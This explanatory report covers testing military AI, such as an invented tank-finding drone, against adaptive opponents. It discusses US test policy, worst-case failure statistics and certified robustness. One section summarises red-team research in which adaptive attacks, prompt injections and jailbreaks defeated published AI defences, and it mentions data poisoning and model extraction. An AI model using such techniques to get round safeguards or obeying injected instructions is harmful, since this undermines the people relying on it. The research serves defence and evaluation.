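# Testing Military AI Against Adaptive Opponents

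## How militaries test weapons, and what an adaptive opponent is

Test and evaluation is the part of military procurement that establishes what a weapon can do, where it fails and whether troops can use it. Testers measure the weapon against its specification, hand it to ordinary soldiers, and try it in conditions as close to combat as safety and money allow. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to test than conventional software, which follows written rules that testers can check. The AI components now common in weapons get their behaviour from training data, and nobody can predict with certainty how one will handle an image or signal unlike those it trained on. Enemies make testing harder still because they study the weapons they face and look for ways to defeat them.

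Most public documents on the subject come from the United States, whose defence ministry has had two names since September 2025. That month, President Donald Trump signed an order that gave the Department of Defense a secondary title, Department of War, and told the rest of the executive branch to recognise it (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). Congress must approve a permanent change, and the House of Representatives voted for the new name in July 2026 (PBS, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming*). This report calls the department "the Pentagon", after its headquarters, but leaves the titles of documents as published.

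### Who tests, and at what stage

Developmental testing comes first and continues as long as engineers are changing the design. It is meant to find faults while they are cheap to fix and to check the system against its specification, for example whether the radio reaches as far as the contract requires, or whether the warhead arms when it should and only then. The company that builds the weapon does much of this testing, and government engineers working with the programme office, the team that manages the purchase, run further tests.

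The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out the department's approach to testing AI. Its main advice to government test teams is to join the project at the start, because developers repeatedly refine machine learning models (software that learns from examples), and each round can change the behaviour that an earlier test measured.

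In operational testing, soldiers, sailors or aircrew with ordinary training use the weapon in missions like those they would carry out in war, with as much of the enemy's force represented as the testers can arrange. On major programmes, US law bars the contractor's staff from taking part, except in jobs they would also do in wartime. Each service runs these tests through an operational test agency separate from the programme office, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center.

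The Pentagon's operational test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees these agencies. Congress passed the law establishing it in 1983 because it wanted someone to judge whether weapons work in combat regardless of the pressure to buy them. The office reports to both Congress and the secretary. It leaves most of the testing to the services, but approves their plans, judges whether the testing was adequate and writes its own evaluation. The Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it had 173 systems under oversight at the end of September 2025, and in the preceding twelve months it approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports.

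Those evaluations cover effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. A weapon is operationally effective if a unit can complete its mission with it, and suitable if it is reliable, available, safe and within the troops' ability to learn. Survivability is how well it survives enemy attack, and lethality is how much damage it can do to the enemy. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness the office could judge in fiscal 2025, it found only 4 fully effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. Weapons usually reach operational testing after long developmental work, so these figures give a rough idea of how much that work fails to uncover. The 2025 sample is small, the figures cover all kinds of systems and not only those with AI, and the office had too little data for a full assessment in 10 of the year's 28 system evaluations.

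Certification runs alongside both kinds of testing. It is a formal finding, often by a specialist authority, that a system meets a requirement, usually for one version under stated conditions. Different bodies certify that an aircraft is fit to fly, that its explosives are safe to handle, and that its computers may join a military network, but none of these certificates covers whether the aircraft will find its target.

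In practice the stages overlap and sometimes happen in the wrong order. Some systems reach troops before any operational testing, which is one reason DOT&E gave for finding tests inadequate in 2025. The office also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that one test can serve several purposes.

### One drone, from data set to fielding

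A small armed drone built to find military vehicles might carry a video camera and a computer running an AI model that marks anything in the picture resembling a tank or an armoured carrier. An operator some kilometres away would look at the marked picture and decide whether to attack. This example is invented, but the technology is in use and has already gone further. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), a commentary in favour of new international rules, describes ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets.

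The developer of the invented drone starts with a data set of thousands of pictures, showing tanks in snow, under trees and at dusk, as well as tractors, buses and lorries. People label what each picture shows. During training, the model labels a picture, and a program compares that label with the human one and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the error. This is called supervised learning. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and most of them have no meaning that a tester could look up.

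From here on, testers can examine the drone at three levels: the model by itself, the complete system, and the mission.

They test the model on labelled pictures that were not used to train it. Government testers use a held-out test set, which they keep from the developer so that nobody can tune the model to it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test pictures show a tank, and that the model marks 190 pictures, 180 of them correctly. Its recall is 90 per cent, because it found 180 of the 200 tanks, and its precision is about 95 per cent, because 180 of its 190 marks are right. This kind of testing is cheap, and a computer can repeat it overnight after every retraining, but it can never be complete. A small colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of different frames has more than two million digits, and testers can only sample them.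 According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Part of the difficulty is that a small change in the input can change the output.

The complete system is the drone as it will fly, with its camera, radio, software, weapon and operator. Developers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, which can change its answers. The camera shakes, the radio drops frames, and the operator has a few seconds to decide. Testers therefore fly the drone over a range against real vehicles or mock-ups and record which steps fail. For an attack to succeed, the model must mark the tank, the radio must deliver the picture, the operator must decide correctly in time, and the weapon must hit. If each step succeeds nine times in ten and the steps fail independently, the attack succeeds only about 66 times in a hundred.

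At the mission level, an infantry company has the drones and orders to keep an armoured column from reaching a bridge, and testers measure whether the column gets there. The company can fail even when the drones perform exactly as specified, because the column took another road or the operators spent the night on false alarms. It can also succeed with drones that perform poorly, if the column's drivers fear them and stay under cover. DOT&E therefore evaluates the unit equipped with the system, not the equipment alone.

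After the tests, a weapon needs its remaining certificates and a decision to field it, which means making it available for operational use. The operator's role determines how senior the officials making that decision must be. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US directive on the subject, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and follows the ordinary path. If a software update lets the drone select and attack vehicles unaided, it becomes an autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions are mostly supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. These rules date from January 2023. A presidential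 memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

### What makes an opponent adaptive

The example so far has not included an opponent. Rain will sometimes blind the drone's camera, motors will wear out, and radios will occasionally fail for no reason anyone can find. Testers have good methods for measuring these problems. They can fly in the rain, run motors until they break, and count random faults over many flights. The rates they measure will stay roughly accurate as long as the drone and the conditions stay the same, and the weather does not change in response to the drone's weaknesses.

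An adaptive opponent is an enemy, or someone playing one, who observes a system and changes behaviour to defeat it. Once a tank crew learn that a drone sees badly in fog, they will move in fog. The drone's failure rate then depends on what the crew know, what they can do and how long they have had to work out a response, so it may differ from the rate testers measured.

The Department of Defense directive's definition of failure includes both accidental causes, such as human error, malfunctions and coding errors, and enemy actions, such as jamming, spoofing and decoys. Troops may see the same result from either, such as a drone that missed, but testers need different methods for each. The directive's policy section covers the enemy in a separate clause, which requires weapons to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The words "realistic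 and practicable" limit the standard to an opponent with a finite budget and finite knowledge, and someone has to decide where that limit lies before a test can begin.

A test that includes hostile equipment can still be a fixed test, meaning one whose cases do not respond to the system. For example, if a test crew switches on a jammer at a set minute and strength, the jammer is one more condition, like rain. The drone faces an adaptive opponent if the jammer's crew is allowed to watch it, move, wait and try something else when an attempt fails.

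An enemy could respond to the vehicle-finding drone in at least three ways. One is to change appearance. Crews can cover a tank with nets or foliage, alter its outline to resemble a civilian lorry, or set out decoys to draw the drone's attacks. Some visual patterns mislead a model even though a human observer would still see a tank. These measures affect the model first, and the result is a missed target or a wasted weapon.

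Another is to disturb the sensors or the data. Jamming can cut the link between drone and operator, false navigation signals can send the drone to the wrong place, and bright light can blind the camera. An attacker can also interfere long before the flight through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that developers use to train or test the model, so that the drone leaves the factory with a weakness. Testing the finished drone on pictures from the same corrupted source may not reveal the problem.

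The third response is to change tactics, which may not involve deceiving the AI. The column can travel at night, split into single vehicles, keep to roads full of civilian traffic, wait under a roof until the drones run out of battery, or attack the operators. In each case, the mission may fail even if the model is as accurate as it was in the laboratory.

US testers already have to take some of this into account. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) requires survivability and lethality testing of AI-enabled systems to include counter-AI techniques, along with data poisoning, interrogation (querying a system to learn about it), evasion and extraction. These do not include tactics such as a tank crew waiting for the drones' batteries to run down.

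### People who play the enemy

Because a real enemy won't take part in a test, militaries use a red team, a group that imitates an enemy and tries to defeat a system to expose its weaknesses. A red team might spend two weeks with the drone looking for coverings that hide a truck from the model, or for a way into the operator's control station.

An opposing force is a unit that plays the enemy in an exercise, with its own aims and freedom to manoeuvre. In the drone's operational test, the opposing force would be the armoured column, whose commander wants to reach the bridge and can choose the road, the time and the formation.

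In a wargame, people make decisions for the opposing sides of a simulated conflict, on a map or a computer, without real forces. Players can try moves that would be too dangerous or expensive on a test range, such as sending a thousand drones against a division, but the designers' rules and estimates determine the losses on each side. If the designers assumed that a drone finds nine tanks in ten, the game's results depend on that number.

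## Why passing a fixed test does not certify a system against an adaptive opponent

Suppose the vehicle-finding drone makes 300 attack runs on a test range, against tanks that the testers placed and covered beforehand, and finds the tank every time. This is evidence of how the drone performs under the conditions on that range, but very little evidence of how it would perform in a war, where the tanks' crews decide where to park and what to hang over the turret.

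### The average case and the worst case

Let x stand for a condition, meaning everything about one encounter that could affect the drone, such as the light, the distance, the background and the covering on the tank. Let f(x) be the probability that the drone fails in condition x. Testers draw their conditions from some mixture, which statisticians call the test distribution, and P(x) is the share of condition x in it. A fixed test gives an estimate of the average failure rate over that mixture:

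R(P) = Σ P(x) f(x)

The formula multiplies how often each condition occurs by how often the drone fails in it, then adds the results. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate for the mix of conditions the testers chose.

In combat, the enemy influences the mixture. They cannot bring about every mixture imaginable, so let 𝒬 be the set of those within reach of their knowledge, equipment and time. The figure that matters to the infantry company defending the bridge is the worst average in that set:

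R* = max over Q in 𝒬 of Σ Q(x) f(x)

If the testers chose the mixture of conditions well, an enemy who does nothing special leaves it roughly as it was on the range. The test mixture P therefore normally belongs to 𝒬, the set of mixtures the enemy can produce, so R*, the highest value of R over 𝒬, is at least as high as R(P). The fixed test sets no limit on how much higher R* can be.

The drone could complete all 300 runs without a failure and still have a weakness that an adaptive opponent could exploit. If its true failure rate on the range were p, it would complete 300 runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^300. That probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so after a perfect score the testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the average failure rate is below roughly 1 per cent. Now suppose the drone's only weakness is that it never recognises a tank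 under a particular type of netting, and such tanks make up 0.1 per cent of the test distribution. The chance that 300 runs include none of them, and so produce a perfect score, is 0.999^300, or 74 per cent.

Their 1 per cent bound would still be correct, since the true average is 0.1 per cent. But a crew that learned about the netting would use it far more often than one time in a thousand. If the enemy got it onto the tanks in 80 per cent of encounters, the drone would fail in 80 per cent of them. A longer test would not solve the problem. With 3,000 runs, the testers would have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the netting at least once, but they would still report, accurately, a failure rate of around 0.1 per cent.

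The result of a fixed test carries over to combat if someone can show how far the enemy can shift the mix of conditions. If no condition becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most k times the tested average. In the netting example, k is 800. Once k reaches 100, a tested failure rate of at most 1 per cent guarantees nothing, because the limit in combat is then 100 per cent. Testers can often set a sensible limit on k for weather, but they will struggle to do so for anything the enemy can paint, park or switch on.

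*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) examines the same problem for software agents that learn by trial and error. To be confident that a failure rate is below some small value ε, random testing needs at least 1/ε trials, so a carmaker that can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles must drive at least that far. An adversary can cause a failure most quickly by finding the condition where failure is most likely and repeating it. In the paper's experiments, testers who drew starting conditions at random needed a median of about 1,000 runs to see a simulated car crash and 110,000 to see a simulated humanoid fall over. A search that had learned where earlier, weaker versions of the agents failed needed 5 and 33 runs, respectively. It chose only from starting conditions that the random test could also have drawn, so the failures were already within the test distribution.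 Researchers have also trained an adversary that beat a Go-playing program of superhuman strength, which shows that high average skill does not rule out such weaknesses.

The worst case needs a limit to be useful as a standard, because every drone fails against a tank inside a tunnel and no army would reject a drone for that. The Pentagon's phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" is meant to set this limit. Testers turn it into a threat model, which states who the opponent is and what they want, know, can access and can spend. Two teams with different threat models can correctly arrive at different values of R* for the same drone.

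### Defences that passed fixed tests and then failed

There is little public evidence about AI weapons. According to the undated programme page for *SABER*, a red-team project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, researchers usually test attacks on AI under far more controlled conditions than those of a battlefield, and the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The clearest measurements come from civilian research, where experiments are cheap and researchers can attack the same defence twice, once with a fixed set of attacks and once with attacks adapted to it.

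The longest record of this problem concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misread them. For years researchers tested their defences mainly against fixed or weak attacks, and stronger attacks soon defeated them. By 2020 nearly all were also reporting tests against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether those tests were good enough. With full knowledge of the models, they attacked thirteen defences recently accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. They got around all thirteen, reducing accuracy under attack to well below the published figures and, in most cases, to the level of a baseline model.

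The people who designed these defences had done adaptive testing, but many had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own. An attack that was adaptive when it was invented had become a fixed test. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools, but someone had first read each paper and its code to look for the weak point. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but five years later Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *AutoAdvExBench*, that a language model working alone could defeat 21 per cent of the real defences in their collection.

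The drone's model has to find objects as well as name them, and an enemy would attack it with a physical object such as a printed patch. Results against these attacks also depend heavily on what the testers assumed. Earlier studies had mostly used patches of one standard size relative to the target. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), a detector with one of the tested defences did no better than an undefended detector once the patch was 1.5 times that size. A wider comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), found that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the existing defences, although a few remained fairly effective. One of those relies on randomness, which makes it harder to tailor an attack to it.

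Researchers then repeated the exercise on language models, the software behind chatbots and a growing number of office and command tools. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its own rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email or, in a military setting, an intercepted message. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against these attacks, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose attack methods likely to suit each defence. Some methods were automated, including one in which a language model proposes an attack, sees the result and tries again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers and $20,000 in prizes.

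The attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions had held the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks to as little as 1 per cent, but the search beat both more than 95 per cent of the time. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The most resistant of the filters, which screen text before it reaches the model, failed 71 per cent of the time. Knowledge of the defence helped but was not essential. Against a defence that relies on a hidden check, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowing about the check and 95 per cent with full details. The human competitors beat every scenario, while the automated search had a 69 per cent success rate on a subset that both tried.

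Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and many tries at each case, and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also warn against comparing figures across defences, because the benchmarks differed. Their results show that the original near-zero figures measured resistance to particular known attacks, although readers had taken them to measure resistance to attackers in general.

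US government testers had already found a similar gap in one commercial model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests that the center and its British counterpart ran on an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The agent used a version of Anthropic's Claude that resisted known attacks well, with the strongest succeeding 11 per cent of the time. The red team then wrote new attacks using one group of tasks and measured them on tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three environments they were not designed for.

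Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested seven existing defences. They took the highest attack success rate against each defence, and on one model the average of these rates rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On another model it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. They also trained their own defence on deliberately varied attacks, and all six adaptive methods they tried against it succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers ran these attacks themselves, without access to the model's internals, so the result deserves the caution that Tramèr and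 colleagues' thirteen cases suggest.

OpenAI has reported the strongest improvement. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack others and used its attacks to harden GPT-5.6. The hardened model resisted every attack in a 2025 set of human-written attacks. When the attacking model could adapt to it in the same scenarios, still under 4 per cent of attacks succeeded. But on tougher attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that the company had kept out of training, the hardened model defended itself successfully between a little over 50 per cent and 89 per cent of the time. Testing only on the 2025 set would have given a perfect score and missed these failures.

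Another approach leaves the model unchanged and puts a separate program between it and its tools to block any action outside a list of permitted ones. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warned that these programs had been tested mostly on fixed benchmarks. They then tried an adaptive attack on one of the programs, Progent, which withstood it. They describe this result as a single small data point, from one hand-written attack on a weak model.

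| Study | System or defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Marking or repeating trusted instructions | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| CAISI | Agent running a 2024 Claude model | 11% | 81% |
| He and colleagues | Seven defences, average of the highest rates | 21.7% | 41.8% |
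| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 0% | under 4% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Such percentages depend on what the researchers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They broke every model, but the success rate, calculated as successes divided by all attempts, ranged only from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. A rate of 0.5 per cent still means one success in every 200 attempts, and successes accumulated steadily throughout the competition. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

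Whether one successful attack in 200 attempts is tolerable depends on how much the attacker risks with each attempt. Someone sending emails risks almost nothing, while a tank crew testing a new covering under live drones may lose the tank. The civilian experiments therefore favour the attacker in ways that a battlefield often would not. However, an enemy who captures a working drone can test coverings against it in a shed with little risk.

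### Changed systems and familiar tests

A passed test can also lose its value without any enemy action. If the developer retrains the drone's model, f(x) becomes a different function, and the 300 clean runs and any certificate based on them apply only to the old version. Some AI agents can change without any update because they keep a memory of past work and choose their own sources, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out. Retesting after changes and at intervals addresses this problem. But reusing the same cases can only restore the old claim for the new version, and the enemy is as free to choose the conditions as before.

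A fixed test also becomes less reliable when the developer can see its cases, because the model's score on them may rise without any improvement elsewhere. The score then no longer gives a fair estimate even of average performance. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes how public leaderboards for AI models encourage this overfitting, which can happen without any intent to cheat. Wallace and colleagues note that models trained on limited collections of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

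Automated attacks can also become outdated. Several research groups test image defences with standard suites of attack programs, which try to make a model choose any wrong label. Some newer defences add dummy labels that stand for no real object. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), the attack pushes the model towards a dummy label because that is the easiest wrong answer, which does the defended system no harm and leads testers to severely overestimate its robustness.

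A held-out test set solves part of this problem because its score again gives a fair estimate of average performance. Secrecy does less to stop an enemy. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes a proof that hiding which of several tests is in use can weaken an attacker who settles on one strategy only if no single strategy is best against all the tests. Even a secret held-out set is still a sample from the testers' own idea of the battlefield.

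### What a fixed test can establish

Fixed tests are still necessary, partly because a failure in one is conclusive. If known decoys fool the drone in half of its fixed trials, an adaptive enemy can do at least that well by buying the same decoys. A fixed test therefore sets a minimum standard that any candidate must meet before anyone spends money on a red team. It can also expose weaknesses that an adaptive search misses. The automated search in *AutoDojo* (2026) did worse than a blunt fixed attack on some combinations of defence and task, mostly where the defence was already weak. A real attacker would use the blunt attack in those cases, so the sensible estimate of the threat is the higher of the two results. Even that is only a lower limit on R*, since someone may later find a better attack.

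Fixed cases also help testers catch regressions, which are faults that a new version introduces. If two versions of the drone's model are tested on the same 1,000 pictures and the newer one misses twice as many tanks, the update caused the decline. The cause is harder to isolate in an adaptive test, because the opponent may have improved between the two trials.

Fixed tests are also used to compare products, which is less demanding than certifying them. Schwartz and colleagues note that benchmarks let evaluators rank models on identical tasks and set minimum thresholds, though they rarely define what level is adequate. But the ranking can mislead once an opponent adapts. In He and colleagues' study, some of the defences with the best fixed scores had attack success rates of up to 50 per cent under adaptive attack. Competitions with human attackers offer a better basis for ranking. According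 to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which discusses the results Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the 13 models differed sharply in robustness. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and the reverse was much less common.

Average performance is the right measure for accidents, which do not respond to the drone, and some researchers extend this reasoning to enemies. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) includes tests against an attacker who does not know which defence is in place and reuses patterns made for an undefended detector. The paper calls this adversary "weaker but more realistic". Many opponents will lack the time, money or engineers to study a particular drone, and a defence that stops them is worth having. Nasr and colleagues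 found that filters, for example, could still block unsophisticated attacks. But attackers are likely to learn more about the defence as a war goes on, because drones crash and fall into enemy hands, crews compare notes, and better-equipped allies share what they know.

### Mathematical guarantees and their limits

For some models, researchers can address the worst case directly by proving that no change to an input, up to a stated size, will alter the answer. They call such a proof a certificate of robustness, which is different from the formal certification of a weapon. In the notation used earlier, it bounds f(x) over a set of conditions, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

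Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the main methods and argue that users expect too much of them. One of the group works at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In randomised smoothing, a computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the model gives most often. The certificate is a radius r around the picture:

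r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

Here σ is the noise strength, a is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that received the winning label, b is a cautious estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With high confidence, no altered picture within distance r gets a different label. Distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

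Some invented but plausible numbers show how small this protected zone can be. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. The drone's small colour frame has 921,600 values, so an attacker who spread a change of that size evenly would alter each value by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness level. If a tank fills 100 by 50 pixels of the frame and a net over it shifts each of the 15,000 values in that area by 0.3, the distance is about 37. That is more than a hundred times the certified radius, so the guarantee, though true, does not cover the net.

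Stronger noise gives a larger radius, but the model must then recognise tanks through that noise. The size of the radius is only part of the mismatch. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates of this type are unlikely to cover rotation or a shift of the object within the frame, and both occur in a drone's video every time it banks. A tank crew can also use nets, foliage, smoke or decoys, or take a different road, and nobody has a formula that turns those choices into a radius. The attacks that a certificate does cover, tiny adjustments to pixel values, would mostly require access to the drone's video feed, and an enemy with that access could probably do worse things.

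A certificate also applies to the answer the model gave, which may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that produces the same label for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless. If the drone mistakes a netted tank for a lorry, that mistake can be certified too. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack that exploited this by making changes too large for the certified limit but hard for a person to notice, so that the altered picture received a false certificate of its own. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so they advise showing them only to trusted users.

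Guarantees are more useful when they restrict what a system may do. The program that Narisetty and colleagues tested does this by checking each action against rules, without trying to recognise malicious text. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) goes further, with a proof that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. Adaptive attackers, including one with an insider's knowledge, tried 12 times to authorise an action this way and failed each time. Beyond what the proof covers, the evidence came from a fixed test suite, in which a defence stopped 94 per cent of injected instructions.

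A comparable rule for the drone would stop it from releasing a weapon outside a marked area, whatever its camera appeared to show. Engineers could verify the rule in the code, and netting or painted patterns would not affect it. But the rule would still depend on the drone knowing its position, so an enemy who can send false navigation signals would attack the drone's navigation instead.

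## Planning the test: which opponent, what access, what data

Before the vehicle-finding drone flies against an adaptive opponent, the test planners have to decide which mission matters, who the enemy is, how much of the drone the people playing that enemy may see, and what they may do to it. They also have to choose the data and decide what counts as success.

US planners start from the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024. It governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems and live fire testing, which measures their survivability and lethality. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the method that trained the drone's model, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The Pentagon intends to update the manual once it has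 mature procedures for both.

That had not happened by July 2026, when the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the December 2024 edition with no changes. In the same month, Kelley (2026) reported on the growth of the Pentagon's generative AI portal in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Reinforcement learning also has military uses, including vehicle navigation, electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing. Such systems are still subject to the general rules for operational testing, but not to the manual's AI-specific procedures.

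### The mission and the harm

Planners will find more of what can go wrong if they start from the mission than if they start from the model's specification and ask how an enemy might lower its accuracy, though it takes longer. The infantry company uses its drones to keep an armoured column from reaching a bridge. Missed tanks help the column, as do false alarms that keep the operators busy. An attack on a civilian bus could damage the company's cause more than several missed tanks. Each of these harms gives the enemy a different aim, and planners who think only about missed tanks will overlook the possibility that someone could make a bus look like a tank.

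Manual 5000.101 requires a mission-based risk assessment to decide how much testing a system needs. The assessment should describe the risks to the user, test objectives, programme and military operations, with numbers where possible. The test strategy must draw on this assessment, and test organisations use it to decide when to hold and repeat readiness reviews. The manual does not set out a method.

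The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual on testing systems against computer attack, describes a process that planners can borrow. A working group collects the mission scenarios, the system's design, current intelligence, known weaknesses and earlier test results. It traces the paths an attacker could take to reach a function the mission depends on, and assesses the risk of each path. Operators, design engineers, defenders and people playing the attacker then work through the scenarios in a wargame. The group's report describes the attacks in detail, ranks the weaknesses and recommends fixes and tests. The findings should "inform, and not limit" later testing, so a red team may also look for weaknesses that the group missed.

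Ranking the possible attacks is the difficult part. Risk assessments commonly multiply how likely an event is by how much harm it would do. This works for engine failures but badly for deliberate attacks, because an enemy will repeat whatever succeeds, however rare it was before. Planners can rank attacks better by asking how much harm each would do and how easily the enemy could discover and repeat it.

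Harm to civilians also falls under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and the manual requires test strategies to show how a system meets them. Programmes may get little central help with this. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to findings by Congress's audit office reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

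### The opponent

In its test frameworks, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) recommends writing a threat model. The frameworks cover the AI model, its human operators, the integration of the system and its operational use. According to the Department of Defense guidebook's summary of the frameworks, testers should use the threat model to identify attacks and the failures each could cause, write test cases from these, and add automated tests to find new weaknesses. The guidebook adds that building and updating threat models usually takes considerable expertise and money.

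Planners can copy a particular enemy unit or invent a stronger, more general one. A copy is easier to defend in a budget meeting because all its equipment comes from intelligence reports. An invented opponent gives some protection against mistakes in those reports, but a programme office can dismiss its successes as unrealistic. The cyber manual requires test plans to account for both the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, which suggests two threat models for the drone.

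Whichever opponent they choose, the planners must also cover the attacks that Manual 5000.101 requires in survivability and lethality testing: data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. An enemy might poison the drone's model by slipping mislabelled pictures into its training data, and a tank crew could evade the model with a misleading pattern. An enemy could interrogate a captured drone by showing it pictures and noting which ones it marks.

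The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, which describes ordinary data analysis. The CDAO frameworks describe the attack, in which an adversary queries a system to work out sensitive information inside it. Interrogation and extraction matter mainly because an enemy who has learned how the model behaves can later design a better evasion.

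This list appears in the manual's chapter on live fire testing, and the chapter on operational testing has no equivalent. Operational test plans must still account for conditions that push a system outside its expected limits, including malicious poisoning. But testers could attack the model in a laboratory, fly the drone with soldiers in a separate trial, and never see what operators do when an attack succeeds. Planners can prevent this by scheduling at least one trial in which testers attack the model while soldiers operate the drone.

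### How intelligence becomes a test requirement

Testers rarely know the enemy first-hand. Under Manual 5000.101, the under secretary for intelligence oversees intelligence support to weapons programmes and advises the operational test office on it. The cyber manual requires its working group to ask the intelligence services for an analysis of the threat to the particular system, and to use the latest relevant reports as the threat, the system or the mission changes.

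Suppose analysts report that the brigade expected at the bridge has received a new net that breaks up a tank's outline. The planners turn this into a testable requirement, such as finding a tank under the net at 800 metres in daylight in at least eight attempts out of ten. The test team then has to obtain or copy the net, which can be difficult because surrogates for enemy equipment are scarce. Once it has the net, the team photographs tanks under it for the held-out test set and schedules flights against them.

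The requirement now includes the net as a fixed condition, but it leaves out the enemy's ability to replace the net with something else. The planners could instead require the drone to keep an opposing force from getting more than two of its ten vehicles to the bridge, after that force has had two weeks to prepare with materials a battalion can obtain. This version tests adaptation, but contractors have reason to dislike it, because they cannot check beforehand whether they will pass and the result depends partly on how good the opposing force is. A contract can tie payment to the fixed requirement, while the government uses the adaptive one to decide whether to field the drone.

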